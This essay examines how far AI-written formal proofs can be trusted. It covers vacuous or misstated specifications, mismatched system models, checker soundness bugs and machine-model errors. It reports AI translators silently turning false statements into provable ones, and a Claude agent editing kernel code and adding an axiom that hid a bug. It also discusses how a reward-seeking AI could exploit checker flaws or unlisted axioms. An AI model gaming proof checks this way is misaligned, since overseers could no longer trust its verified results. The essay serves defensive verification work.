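On this view, Claude could prove crash-freedom for 123 libraries because that property can be defined without saying what anyone wants. A JSON parser and a web server have different purposes, but neither should crash, so almost the same theorem works for both. There is no similarly general test for whether an AI's plan is good for the people it affects. Dickson anticipated this in 2024, writing that preventing crashes is very different from guaranteeing good behaviour in a messy world. He also expected AI to help with proofs much sooner than with models and specifications.

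The sceptics are right that the October work made proofs easier to produce without making world models more reliable, but the work is still relevant to AI safety. Hatfield-Dodds accepts that secure software can be part of a safety plan, though not a substitute for work on AI itself. Others in the same discussion add that almost any plan fails if someone can steal the model.

Cheap proofs will also help settle part of the dispute. Dickson argued that a proof that a drone can never hurt anyone would be so valuable that someone would already have one if it were practical. In 2024, supporters could reply that proofs were too expensive, but that reply is now harder to make. If companies still have no such proofs in a few years, the most likely explanation will be Dickson's, that nobody knows how to write the model.

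## Whether the theorem says what people wanted

It may be impossible to specify harm to people, and both people and AI systems make mistakes even when they specify ordinary software. These mistakes matter more now that proofs take little effort, because an AI can prove a badly stated theorem as easily as a good one.

In 2026 Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, had Claude Opus 5.5 describe one of the company's software packages in Lean. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of bug fixes. Tolmach and Klaus think this is an excellent way to find bugs, but not a way to show that code is correct. Claude's formal description of the program may not match the real code, and the theorem may not match what people wanted the code to do. A proof assistant cannot detect either mistake. Tolmach and Klaus add that an AI rewarded for finishing proofs has an incentive to weaken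 the theorem instead of looking for the bug.

### How a false sum became a theorem

If 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) is nine times as large, or 45. Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026), in *FaithformBench*, changed the 45 to 51 and gave the false statement to Kimina, an AI system that translates mathematics into Lean. Kimina's translation was:

> For every natural number x, if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51.

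This theorem is true because it has no cases to cover. In the original, x was a real number, about 1.465, but Kimina made it a natural number (a whole number that is zero or more). The powers of 3 are then 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on, and none is 5. The theorem would still be true with a million in place of 51. Logicians call such a theorem vacuous, and Lean correctly accepts a proof of it.

When Kimina received the correct statement, with 45, it made x a real number. So it could pick the right kind of number, but did not when doing so would have left the statement false.

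A program's specification is vacuous if no input can meet its precondition. For example, an AI could prove that any function correctly sorts every list of negative length.

### A sorting program that returns nothing

A specification can also require too little. Suppose someone wants a program that sorts lists of numbers, and an AI writes the specification "the output is in order", meaning that no number is larger than the one after it. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, since an empty list has no numbers to be out of order.

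Adding that the output must be as long as the input excludes the empty list, but a program could still turn 3, 1, 2 into 0, 0, 0. If every number in the output must also occur in the input, the program could return 1, 1, 1. What finally works is to require every number to occur equally often in both lists:

> count(v, output) = count(v, input), for every number v.

Other mistakes are harder to see. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives an example from calculus. A continuous function f on a closed interval, such as the numbers from 0 to 1, always has a highest point. In other words, "there is an x such that, for every y, f(y) ≤ f(x)". If a translator swaps "there is an x" and "for every y", the theorem becomes "for every y, there is an x such that f(y) ≤ f(x)". This is true of any function, because x can be the same point as y. In Lean, the two versions contain the same symbols in a slightly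 different order.

Proof checking helps remove specifications that are too strong, but not those that are too weak. People usually find a mistake that makes a theorem false, because the proof attempt gets stuck and someone investigates. A mistake that makes the theorem trivial is easier to miss because the proof goes through quickly.

### How often AI misstates mathematics

Cornish and colleagues built a test to measure this. They took 12,784 steps from mathematical solutions that people had checked, and had a language model alter each step slightly to make it false. Eight AI systems translated both versions into Lean, and a separate AI prover tried to prove or refute each translation. If the prover could prove the translation of a false step, the translator had almost certainly changed the meaning, which Cornish and colleagues call silent correction.

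The four systems built specially for translation all made silent corrections often. Goedel, the best of them at translating correct steps, made the most on the three harder sets of problems. These corrections are probably a side effect of training, since developers train such systems to produce Lean that works. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, made considerably fewer. However, the test can miss errors. A system that translated every true step as "0 = 0" and every false one as "0 = 1" would get a perfect score.

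*LeanSide* (2026) describes a similar problem in a system that checks students' proofs. Experts judged that the system had misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps, but 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In 12 cases, the student had made a small error, such as multiplying matrices of incompatible sizes, that Lean would not accept even as a statement. The system kept revising its translation until Lean accepted it, which removed the error the system was supposed to find.

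Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, measured how much this kind of revision helps and harms. They had an AI agent based on GPT-5.2 translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. The agent could search Lean's library and see the compiler's error messages. Lean accepted 87.2% of the translations as well-formed, but only 57.7% of all the translations were both well-formed and, according to two AI judges, the same in meaning as the original. (Tolmach and Klaus cite 89.5% and 60.5%, apparently from an earlier version of the study.) Three people reviewed the 67 well-formed translations that the judges had rejected, and a majority agreed that 54 of them, nearly a quarter of the 227, had the wrong meaning.

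Without tools, GPT-5.2 produced 54 well-formed translations, and the judges accepted 45. With the compiler's error messages, it produced 203, and the judges accepted 127. The number of well-formed translations that the judges rejected also rose, from 9 to 76.

Some of the errors would be easy for a reader to miss. In one textbook statement, any set of matrices closed under multiplication and inverses contains the identity matrix. The agent's translation looks the same, but Lean's library gives any matrix without an inverse an "inverse" of zero. A set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets the conditions but doesn't contain the identity. A reader would have to know how the library defines an inverse to notice this.

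Newer models do much better. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, working without tools, produced well-formed translations of 94.3% and 96.0% of the statements. GPT-5.2 judged these translations and rejected 54, but a review by two newer models classified only 4 of the 54 as real translation errors. The true number of errors may be somewhat higher, because nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted, and Opus 5.5 was one of the two reviewers. Both translating models may also have seen the textbooks in training. Even so, the improvement over GPT-5.2 is large.

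It also creates a new difficulty, which Zhang and colleagues describe with a formula. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 10% of good translations and wrongly accepts 10% of bad ones. If 300 of 1,000 translations are bad, it rejects 270 bad ones and 70 good ones, so 79% of its rejections are real errors. If 10 are bad, it rejects 9 bad ones and 99 good ones, so 8% of its rejections are real errors. People who check those rejections will mostly find nothing wrong, and may stop looking carefully.

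Misstated theorems have apparently also reached published work. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts about 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three of them for errors within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that about 38 of 290 machine-checked files from the release (13%) did not state the theorem claimed in their paper. Novaknown gives no source for this figure, so it is weaker evidence than the studies.

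### How often AI misstates what a program should do

A software specification can be wrong in its precondition or in its postcondition, which defines the correct outputs for each valid input. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could write both for 581 problems from Codeforces, a competitive programming website. The agents wrote their specifications for Verus, the tool Claude used to verify its Python interpreter.

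One of their examples, simpler than the actual problems, is a program that finds the first place where a number occurs in a sorted list. In the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30, 20 first occurs at position 1, counting from zero. If the specification required only that the list have a 20 at the returned position, it would also accept positions 2 and 3, and someone could prove a faulty program "correct".

Agarwal and colleagues graded the specifications by turning them into programs and running them on valid and invalid inputs, and on right and wrong outputs. Many of the test cases came from "hacks", which are inputs that competitors devise to break one another's programs. A specification passed only if it classified every case correctly.

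Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model tested, passed on 77.8% of the problems, GPT-5.3-Codex on 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 on 51.1%. The three open-weight models passed on between 21.5% and 25.5%. Companies have since released better models, so these scores probably understate what AI can do now. The difficulty of the problems doesn't fully explain the failures, because GPT-5.3-Codex could often solve problems that it had specified wrongly. When Agarwal and colleagues had it write ordinary programs for 187 of those problems, it solved 153.

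The Codeforces problems also come with careful written descriptions, because competitors need to know exactly what to do. Many real programs have no description that clear, so an AI would have to work out what people wanted as well as how to state it.

### When the formal description doesn't match the code

In some projects, an AI writes a formal description of an existing program, and the proofs are about that description. The theorem may then state exactly the property people wanted without establishing it for the program they run.

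The database Etcd, for example, keeps copies of its data on several computers and uses Raft, a published method, to keep the copies in agreement. When researchers asked Claude to describe Etcd's version of Raft in TLA+, a language for modelling systems in which many things happen at once, the result was essentially the description from the appendix of the original Raft paper, with very little about how Etcd works. It still looked polished and passed the automatic checks.

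The team built a benchmark to detect such cases, which Cheng, Tang and colleagues (2025) present in *SysMoBench*. It has eleven real systems and tests each AI-written description in four stages:

1. Does it follow the rules of TLA+?
2. Can a computer run it without errors?
3. Does it match the real code?
4. Does it have the safety properties that the system should have?

In the third stage, the researchers run the real program, record the state before and after each action, and check whether the formal description allows that change. The team's SIGOPS article, *Can LLMs model real world systems in TLA+*, reports that leading models scored near 100% on the first stage but averaged only about 46% on matching the code and 41% on the safety properties.

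Claude Sonnet's description of ZooKeeper, a program that helps groups of computers coordinate, shows how the mismatches arise. ZooKeeper's servers elect a leader by voting. If a server changes its vote, the real program replaces the old vote, but Claude's description kept both. When a message arrives from a later round of voting, the real program updates its own round number and then handles the message. The description never handled such messages. The second error is particularly serious because it happens in every election, and a proof about the description would not cover anything the real program does after receiving such a message.

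The team has since built Specula, a specialised AI agent that gets full scores on matching the code and on the safety properties. AI can therefore write much better descriptions when it studies the code closely and has suitable tools. However, the third stage only covers actions that the researchers recorded. In one test of a lock (a mechanism that controls which parts of a program can use shared data), the recorded run never used one of the lock's functions, so the benchmark provided no evidence about whether the description of that function was correct.

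### Why the 123 libraries mostly avoid these problems

The October theorems are about the compiled binary itself, so they don't rely on an AI-written description of the program that could differ from the real one. The machine model could still be wrong, but it is the same for all 239 entry points.

The theorem is also short enough for a person to read, and almost everyone would agree that programs should not crash. Its main condition is that the input is under 64 MiB, which is true of most inputs people care about.

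Finally, the tests were written before anyone planned to prove things about them, so Claude could not choose easy ones. Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, had the same advantage, because Lean's shared library already contained a definition of the hypothesis that mathematicians had reviewed. Novaknown considers this the proof's strongest point, since the most common way to fool a checker is to prove a slightly different statement. People can be confident about what the 17.4-million-line proof establishes even though nobody yet understands why it works.

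A mistake in converting fuzz tests to theorems could still affect all 239, but one form is far easier to examine carefully than 239 separately written specifications.

### Bugs that never cause a crash

Such a general property leaves out whatever is particular to each program. For example, a file-sharing server might check that a user has logged in but not that the requested file belongs to them. Any logged-in user could then read everyone's files. The server might still never crash or misuse memory, so a crash-freedom theorem about it could be true.

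Programmers call this a logic bug, which Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines as behaviour that conflicts with the implicit rules for how a program should work. An oracle is any method of telling whether a program has gone wrong. A crash is a general-purpose oracle because it signals a fault in almost any program. The file server gives no such signal, so to recognise the bug, a tester has to know that users should read only their own files and files shared with them.

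Someone who wanted to prove that the server has no such bug would need the same knowledge. They would have to write down, at a minimum, that

> if user u can read file f, then u owns f or the owner of f has shared it with u.

This rule would make no sense for a JSON parser or a decompressor. So using one property for every library, which worked for the 123, cannot remove logic bugs in general. It can remove some where a programmer has already written the rule into the test as an assertion.

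These bugs are common enough to matter in important software. *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Anthropic's study found new ones in macOS, the Rust compiler, Caliptra (a security component for computer chips) and eBPF (a part of Linux that runs small programs inside the kernel). The researchers tried four ways of using language models to find logic bugs, and the simplest worked best.

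That is mildly encouraging for specification. A model that can recognise when a program breaks an unwritten rule must have inferred the rule, at least roughly, and could suggest it to a person as a theorem to prove. But a search for bugs can succeed even if the model often infers the rules wrongly, because people can check each suspected bug and discard the false ones. If a model gets a rule wrong in a specification and people don't notice, the result is a valid proof of the wrong property.

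### Looking for mistakes in a specification

The easiest mistake to check for is an impossible condition. Before trusting a theorem, its author can rule this out by giving an example that meets the conditions. Nobody could have done this for Kimina's theorem, since no natural number x gives 3^x = 5. An AI prover can also try to derive a contradiction from the conditions alone, and if it succeeds, the theorem is vacuous.

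This check should be routine because it takes so little effort, but it catches only the worst cases. A sorting specification that applied only to lists with one item would pass, even though a program that did nothing would satisfy it. The October theorems also need a check on the machine model, because they cover every run the model allows. If a mistake in the model left some input with no allowed runs, the theorem would be vacuous for that input, even if the input met the size condition.

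A more demanding method is to plant faults and see whether the specification rejects them. For the input 3, 1, 2, a sorting specification should accept 1, 2, 3 and reject an empty list, 0, 0, 0 and 1, 1, 1. This would have exposed every faulty version above within seconds. *VerusEval* (2026) sets out the conditions precisely. Let P be the precondition and Q the postcondition:

- For a valid input with the right output, both P and Q must hold.
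- For a valid input with a wrong output, P must hold and Q must fail.
- For an invalid input, P must fail, or the program must halt with an error.

P must hold in the second case because otherwise a specification could avoid accepting the wrong output just by classifying the valid input as invalid.

Tests catch more faulty specifications when they include invalid inputs and wrong outputs. When Agarwal and colleagues used only valid inputs and right outputs, GPT-5.3-Codex appeared to specify 77% of the problems correctly. Adding invalid inputs and wrong outputs reduced this to 58%. Tests can also help an AI repair its work. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026), AI wrote specifications for 110 programs. Four had preconditions that were too weak or postconditions that were too strong, and Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all four after seeing which tests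 had failed.

The test in which Anthropic and Theorem planted seven bugs in the October project served the same purpose for crash-freedom. But people can plant only the faults they think of. The Codeforces hacks are so useful because they come from competitors who were trying hard to break real programs. Asking an AI to look for mistakes is a poor substitute. When GPT-5.3-Codex judged its own specifications, it approved 49 of 191 that the tests had shown to be wrong.

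If the specification or formal description can run as a program, developers can also run it and the real code on the same inputs and compare the results. Anthropic and Theorem tested Claude's Python interpreter this way. Like all testing, this covers only the inputs someone tries, and it doesn't show which of the two is right when they differ. Tolmach and Klaus recommend it especially for descriptions that a translation program produces by fixed rules. When a comparison reveals a bug in one of those rules, correcting the rule fixes every description that used it, whereas correcting a description written by a language model fixes only that one.

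Developers can sometimes derive a specification from existing code instead of writing a new one, as Theorem did with lf-lean, but a new program that meets it will keep the old code's faults. If the file server's owner had AI rewrite the server in a safer language this way, the proof would guarantee that the new version still let any user read everyone's files.

The last method is to have two people or AI systems write the specification separately, then try to prove the two versions equivalent. Zhang and colleagues tried this with 183 pairs of translations. In each pair, an expert had approved one translation and the AI judges had accepted the other. Automatic provers proved 113 of the pairs equivalent, including 67 written in noticeably different ways. The other 70 may also be equivalent, since failing to find a proof doesn't show that two statements differ.

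Agreement between two specifications is better evidence that they are correct if their writers tend to make different mistakes. If two models each misstate 5% of specifications, and their errors are independent, both will be wrong about the same specification only 0.25% of the time. But if they share a misunderstanding in 2% of cases, having both write the specification cannot bring the error rate below 2%. Language models learn from much the same text, so they probably share many misunderstandings. In the same study, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 1,309 of the 1,326 translations that GPT-5.2 accepted, but Zhang and colleagues warn that this is not independent confirmation.

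Two careful authors can also agree because the request they both received left something out. Fedorin (2026), in *So You Want to Build a Mainstream Formally Verifiable Language*, argues that whether a specification suits its purpose usually depends on the world outside the program, so better programming tools cannot fully settle it. The file server, for example, has no correct specification for an AI to find until someone decides whether a manager may read an employee's files and who gets access when an owner dies.

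## Whether the checker and the machine model can be trusted

Even a theorem that is exactly what people wanted may not protect them, because the checker may have wrongly accepted its proof or real computers may behave differently from the machine model. Experts have tolerated the risk of a flawed checker for decades because an honest mistake in a proof rarely coincides with a flaw in the checker. But a capable AI might look for such a flaw, especially if its developers reward it for every proof the checker accepts.

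For a crash-freedom theorem like the ones Claude proved in October, the trusted base has six main parts besides the specification.

| Part | What an error could do | How people could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Rocq's checker | Accept a proof of something false | Run a separately written checker on the same proof |
| Added axioms | Let the AI assume what it was supposed to prove | List every axiom the theorem depends on |
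| RISC-V model | Describe instructions that real processors carry out differently | Run the same code on the model and on real processors |
| Linux process model | Leave out something the real kernel does | Compare it with real system calls, or prove the kernel correct |
| Loading of the binary | Start the program with the wrong contents in memory | Compare memory with the file, or prove the loader correct |
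| Hardware | Change a value in memory, so that even a correct program crashes | Use memory that detects errors, and repeat the run on another machine |

The theorem may be false if the checker or the axioms are wrong. If one of the other four is wrong, the theorem may be true of the modelled computer but not of the one people use.

### How a small core rechecks a proof

A proof assistant is a large program, and most of it helps people find proofs. Rocq's users can run search procedures, called tactics, that try many possible steps and keep the ones that work. Claude can use these or write its own. Tactics don't have to be correct, because Rocq's core checks every step of the finished proof.

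Take the image program from earlier, which copies n pixels into a buffer with room for 100. At some point the proof has established that i < n and n ≤ 100, and needs to conclude that i < 100. It can use a general fact that someone has already proved:

> For all whole numbers a, b and c, if a < b and b ≤ c, then a < c.

The proof names this fact and supplies i for a, n for b and 100 for c, along with proofs that i < n and n ≤ 100. The core makes the substitutions, confirms that the two supplied facts have exactly the required form, and accepts i < 100. If Claude had shown only that n ≤ 200, the forms would not match and the core would reject the step, whether Claude had made a mistake or was trying to cheat.

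Kleppmann says that the checker is a small amount of code that is itself verified, so it is virtually impossible to sneak an invalid proof past it. This is about right for honest mistakes, but it overstates how thoroughly people have verified the checkers in everyday use. In *Coq Coq Correct!*, Sozeau and colleagues (2020) proved the correctness of a checker for much of the logic of Rocq (then called Coq), partly because people had found an average of one critical bug a year in the core that Rocq normally uses.

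A soundness bug is a flaw that lets a checker accept a proof of something false. One is enough to make any statement provable, because anything follows from a contradiction. Someone who got a checker to accept that 0 = 1 could then "prove" that a program never crashes, even if it crashes on every input. The developers of Agda, another proof assistant, have received more than 80 reports of soundness bugs and have closed most of those reports.

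Soundness bugs rarely affect proofs written in good faith, because triggering one usually takes a strange combination of features that nobody would write by accident. This gives little protection against a prover that deliberately looks for such combinations. Defenders can look for them too, by asking an AI to prove that 0 = 1. Any proof the checker accepts will show the developers what to fix. If the AI fails, that is some evidence that the checker is sound, but a more capable AI might still succeed.

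### Axioms and unfinished steps

An AI can get around the checker without a soundness bug by assuming what it was supposed to prove. It can do this by adding an axiom, which is a statement that the checker accepts without proof. Every proof assistant needs some basic assumptions, and Lean's mathematical library uses three standard axioms, but anyone can add more. If a file contains the axiom "this program never crashes", the core will accept a one-line proof that the program never crashes.

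noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes a command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on. It also warns that later steps can use one marked "sorry" as if somebody had proved it. Some tactics also hand part of the checking to Lean's compiler to save time, which adds the compiler to the trusted base.

Claude has added an axiom to get past a bug. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, describe how Claude agents helped them verify xv6, a small operating-system kernel that students use. (Zeldovich also co-wrote Anthropic's October post.) One agent had to prove correct a function that sets aside a record for a new file. The agent did not notice a bug in the function. Instead of reconsidering when the proof failed, it changed the kernel's code and added an axiom that hid the problem.

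Nothing suggests that the agent meant to deceive anyone, but the result would look much the same if it had. Kaashoek and Zeldovich's project automatically lists the axioms its main theorem depends on, so people can see any added axiom without reading 1.6 million lines of Rocq.

This defence fails if the AI's file can interfere with the program that lists the axioms. A Lean file can run code while it compiles, which helps people automate proofs but is risky when they don't trust the file's author. The Lean developers offer a tool called comparator for this situation. People write a file that states the theorem without a proof, and specify which axioms they permit. Comparator compiles the AI's file in a sandbox, isolated from the rest of the computer, and exports the finished proof as data. It then checks that the theorem is the one people wrote, that the proof uses only the permitted axioms,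 and that the core accepts every step.

### Six checkers for one proof

Exporting a proof also lets people run other checkers on it. *Why Lean?* (de Moura, 2026) lists multiple independent kernels (the cores of proof assistants) among Lean's strengths. According to Novaknown, six checkers accepted Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Andrew Sutherland, the MIT mathematician who ran most of the checks, said he was more confident in this proof than in any other he had encountered.

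If each of six checkers has a 1% chance of accepting a particular bad proof, and their failures are independent, the chance that all six accept it is 0.01⁶, or one in a trillion.

But checkers can share a flaw. Their developers might have worked from the same description of Lean's logic, or the checkers might all depend on the same export program. If there is a 0.1% chance that a shared flaw lets the bad proof through, adding more checkers can't bring the total chance of accepting it below 0.1%.

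This calculation also assumes that a bad proof arises by accident. An AI that searches for flaws can choose its proof, so if there is a false step that all the checkers accept, the AI may find and use it, even if only one proof in a trillion would trigger the flaw by chance.

Using several checkers still makes the search much harder. An AI that found a different flaw in each of the six could not combine them, because every checker examines the whole proof, and the other five would reject a step that exploited a flaw in only one. The AI would need a flaw that all six share, or a way to interfere with how people run the checkers.

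People can also move a proof to another proof assistant. Kaashoek and Zeldovich have ported their entire xv6 proof from Rocq to Lean. Rocq and Lean have similar logics, so an error in a shared idea could affect both, but their checkers are separate programs.

### How to test a model of a processor

Extra checkers don't help when the machine model is wrong, because they all check proofs about the same model. Like the world models in guaranteed safe AI, a machine model can be imprecise, but it must allow everything the real computer might do.

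A model that allows too much makes proofs harder, and people may discover the error when a proof gets stuck. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found such an error in the RISC-V model adopted by RISC-V International, the standard's organisation, when they could not complete their proof that xv6 handles the processor's translation tables correctly. When a program uses some memory, the processor marks the corresponding table entry. In the model, the processor wrote the entry back without checking that it was still valid, so one core could delete an entry to free the memory and another could accidentally restore it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich submitted a correction, and the model's developers agreed that the problem was real.

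They found a second error when they moved the proof to Lean. In the original model, "A and B" means the processor works out B only if A is true. The tool that translated the model into Lean always worked out both, which matters when working out B also changes something, such as the contents of a register.

A model that allows too few behaviours is more dangerous than one that allows too many, because it makes proofs easier, so no proof gets stuck and exposes the error. To find such errors, people have to compare the model with real behaviour. Kaashoek and Zeldovich wrote short test programs and ran them on a software emulator, a commercial RISC-V board and a simulation of another RISC-V processor. Each program left its result in a 4 KB block of memory. For every result they observed, they set out to prove in Rocq that the model could produce it too.

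Tests with several cores are harder because the same program can give different results from run to run when two cores compete to use the same memory. For each result observed, the proof has to construct an order of events in the model that leads to it. The tests can also miss some possible results. Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran their disk tests only on the emulator, so those tests provide no evidence about physical disks.

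Claude has also produced a model of x86. The main test was to run the user programs from Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux, on the model step by step. The work exposed hundreds of errors in reference documents and a few bugs in processors. A model that faithfully followed the documents would therefore have been wrong in many places, so testing against real processors is essential.

Testing first and proving later also suits other kinds of model. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 copy functions from the standard Python interpreter into Lean. They tested each copy against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before trying to prove anything about it. A second agent then reviewed the work, and 4,071 functions had passed by November.

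Some mistakes about the machine make a theorem useless. Near the end of the xv6 project, Kaashoek and Zeldovich asked an agent to file away its finished work, and it replied that one part was not finished. The theorem that files survive a power failure was vacuous, because it assumed that the computer restarted with a fresh copy of the original disk. A real computer restarts with whatever was on the disk when the power failed. An agent had recorded this problem in a design document, but the document was so long and full of irrelevant detail that neither researcher had read it all. They have since proved a theorem that starts from the real contents of the disk.

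How much an AI could gain from an error in the machine model depends on whether it also chooses the program. In the October project, other people had written the libraries, and Claude supplied only the proofs and some patches. An error in the model would matter only if one of those programs happened to trigger it. An AI that writes its own software could choose instructions that are harmless in the machine model but harmful on a real processor, and still give a valid proof. Running ordinary programs is a weak test for such errors, because the AI could choose instructions or combinations of instructions that ordinary programs never use.

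### What Zellic assumed about x86 and Linux

A proof about a running program also needs assumptions about the kernel and about anything else that can change the program's memory. Leip's announcement of the x86 proof by his team at Zellic is unusually open about these assumptions. Besides assuming that the kernel never refuses memory, the theorem assumes that:

- The processor matches the one in the team's test machine.
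- The kernel either adds no code of its own to the program's memory or adds exactly the code it added on the test machine. (Linux normally adds a small library called the vDSO, which lets programs do things like read the clock quickly.)
- Nothing outside the program interferes with it.
- Nobody has changed certain settings of glibc, the C library.

The first assumption is more restrictive than it sounds, because the C library contains several versions of functions such as string comparison and selects one to suit the processor when the program starts. The same binary may therefore run different instructions on a different processor, and the proof does not cover those instructions.

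The theorem also guarantees that every run that reaches the program's main function ends in a specified way. The program may still crash or get stuck earlier, while the C library is starting up, although the theorem limits what it can do during startup. The October theorems require a normal exit in every run. Zellic's theorem is therefore weaker in this respect, although it applies to a much more realistic computer.

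An administrator could confirm some of these assumptions before running the program, for instance by checking the processor and the C library's settings. The assumption that nothing interferes is harder to check, because it depends on the kernel and on every other program with permission to change this one's memory.

### Replacing the kernel model with a proved kernel

One way to stop relying on a description of the kernel is to prove that the kernel matches it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich did this for xv6, which has 6,657 lines of C and assembly code. Their theorem starts with the computer switched off, the compiled kernel and the initial contents of the disk. If a user types "echo hello world", the theorem guarantees that the only possible response is "hello world" or one of a list of permitted errors.

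For this to be true, the kernel must start correctly, load the right programs, share the processor between them and handle the disk. The proof therefore covers the kernel and the loading of programs, so they no longer have to be trusted. The checker and the models of the processor, memory and devices still have to be.

One of the 11 bugs found in xv6 and its programs involved the processor's instruction cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used instructions. When xv6 started a new program, it did not clear this cache properly, so the processor could run instructions left over from an earlier program. A proof about the new program would have assumed that the processor ran the new program's instructions, so the program could have gone wrong even if the proof was valid.

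Doing the same for Linux would be a far larger task, since its source code is thousands of times longer than xv6's. A more realistic plan for critical systems is to use a smaller kernel such as seL4. Some of the trusted base remains even with seL4. A chart from Proofcraft (2026) shows that the proof of the system's initial setup has only just begun for 64-bit ARM processors.

### The record of earlier verified software

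Past searches for bugs in verified software show which parts of the trusted base tend to fail. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang and colleagues (2011) tested C compilers, including the verified compiler CompCert, by generating random C programs and looking for wrong results. They reported more than 325 bugs to the compilers' developers. The bugs they found in CompCert were in parts that its proof did not cover. In about six years of processor time, they found no bugs in the middle of CompCert, which the proof did cover, although every other compiler they tested had bugs in that part.

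Pedro Fonseca and colleagues (2017) had less reassuring results in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*. They found 16 bugs in three verified systems that run across several computers. Some crashed servers or returned wrong results. The bugs were in the assumptions and tools around the proofs, not in the proofs' logic, and most were where verified code met unverified code. For example, a proof might make a false assumption about how the network or file system behaves. The team then built a tool to test these places, and it could detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

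A more recent case involves libcrux, a library of verified cryptographic code. In November 2025, the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda reported that libcrux produced different keys and signatures from the same starting value on two kinds of computer. Symbolic Software (2026), a cryptography consultancy, traces this to an unverified fallback routine for processors that lack certain instructions. The routine passed the wrong arguments to another function, causing wrong results but no crash.

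The library's developer, CE Labs, replied in February 2026 that nobody had found a bug in the verified code. Symbolic Software then reported three. Two were in the mathematical specification, and the third was in a correctness proof that the developer's documentation described as complete. Symbolic Software was in a public dispute with CE Labs at the time, but others can check its bug reports against the code.

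This record supports the decision to verify whole binaries. In the October proofs, no unverified code runs inside the program, since the theorem covers even the C library. A proof about a libcrux binary for the affected computers would have had to cover the fallback routine too. It would have caught the bug only if the theorem required correct output, because the faulty routine didn't crash. The remaining boundaries are between the program and the kernel and between the model and the hardware. If Fonseca's results are a guide, people should concentrate their testing there.

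### One trusted base for many proofs

Leip has a good reply to worries about the trusted base: people can examine the checker and the machine model once and then use them for every proof. They can therefore put far more effort into examining these shared parts than they could put into any one program. Each program still has its own statements to examine, but these are much smaller than the proofs.

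A shared model also changes how failures are distributed. Suppose each model has a 1% chance of containing a serious error. If each of the 239 October theorems had its own model, and the errors were independent, the chance that all 239 models were sound would be 0.99²³⁹, or about 9%. With one shared model, it is 99%. The expected number of affected theorems is about 2.4 in both cases, but an error in the shared model could affect all 239.

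Sharing a single machine model works well when errors are accidental, because the model gets more scrutiny and one correction fixes the error for every system that relies on it. It is less attractive when an AI is searching for errors, since a single error could be used against all of those systems. People can reduce this danger by having their own AI systems search the model first, and by keeping other protections in place in case that search misses an error.

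"One-time" is also a little optimistic. Zellic's theorem is tied to one processor. New processors and kernels will need new or extended models, and the old proofs may then need repairs. But this work now takes much less effort than it used to. Each time Kaashoek and Zeldovich changed xv6 and recompiled it, many addresses and instructions in the binary moved, and an agent repaired all the affected proofs within several hours. If correcting the model takes similar effort, people will have little reason to keep using a model they know is wrong.

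## Whether anything can be proved about what a neural network does

Claude's October theorems are about code, but the behaviour that most worries people about advanced AI, such as deceiving its users, is learned by a neural network rather than written by a programmer.

### A crash-free program can run any model

A language model needs an ordinary program to run it. The program loads the weights, splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words), does the arithmetic for each layer of the network, and uses the resulting scores to choose the next token. Suppose Claude proved this theorem about the program:

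> For every prompt of up to 100,000 tokens, and every weights file of the right size, the program ends normally, with no crash or memory-safety error.

This would be worth having because no prompt could then let an attacker take over the computer by corrupting the program's memory.

But the theorem would imply nothing about which words the program produces. It covers every weights file, including those of a helpful model, those of a model trained to assist with cyberattacks, and random numbers that produce gibberish, so it cannot help anyone tell them apart.

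A stronger theorem, like the one Keystone aims to prove about its serving software, would show that the program does the network's arithmetic correctly. This would guarantee that the program outputs the words the network defines, but not that those words are true or safe. A proof about the words themselves would have to depend on the values of the network's billions of weights, which the crash-freedom proof can treat as data.

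### Pushing a range of inputs through the layers

Bound propagation is the main way to prove things about a network with particular weights. A network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function, commonly ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Bound propagation starts with a range of inputs and calculates, layer by layer, a range that must contain each neuron's value. If the final range contains no bad outputs, then no input in the starting range can produce one.

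Take a network with two neurons, a and b, in each layer. Both start out equal to the input x, which is between 0 and 1. Each later layer computes

> new a = ReLU(2a − b) and new b = ReLU(2b − a).

Since a and b are equal, 2a − b is just x, so both neurons stay equal to x through any number of layers. But the ranges don't record that a and b are equal. If all we know is that each is between 0 and 1, then 2a − b could be as low as −1 (when a is 0 and b is 1) or as high as 2. ReLU turns negative values into 0, so the range becomes 0 to 2. The next layer gives 0 to 4, and the one after that 0 to 8. After 12 layers the range is 0 to 4,096, although the true value never goes above 1.

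Better tools track how neurons vary together. Some use zonotopes, which *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) describes as a centre point plus a set of directions for moving away from it. In the example, a and b would share a single direction, and the range would stay exact.

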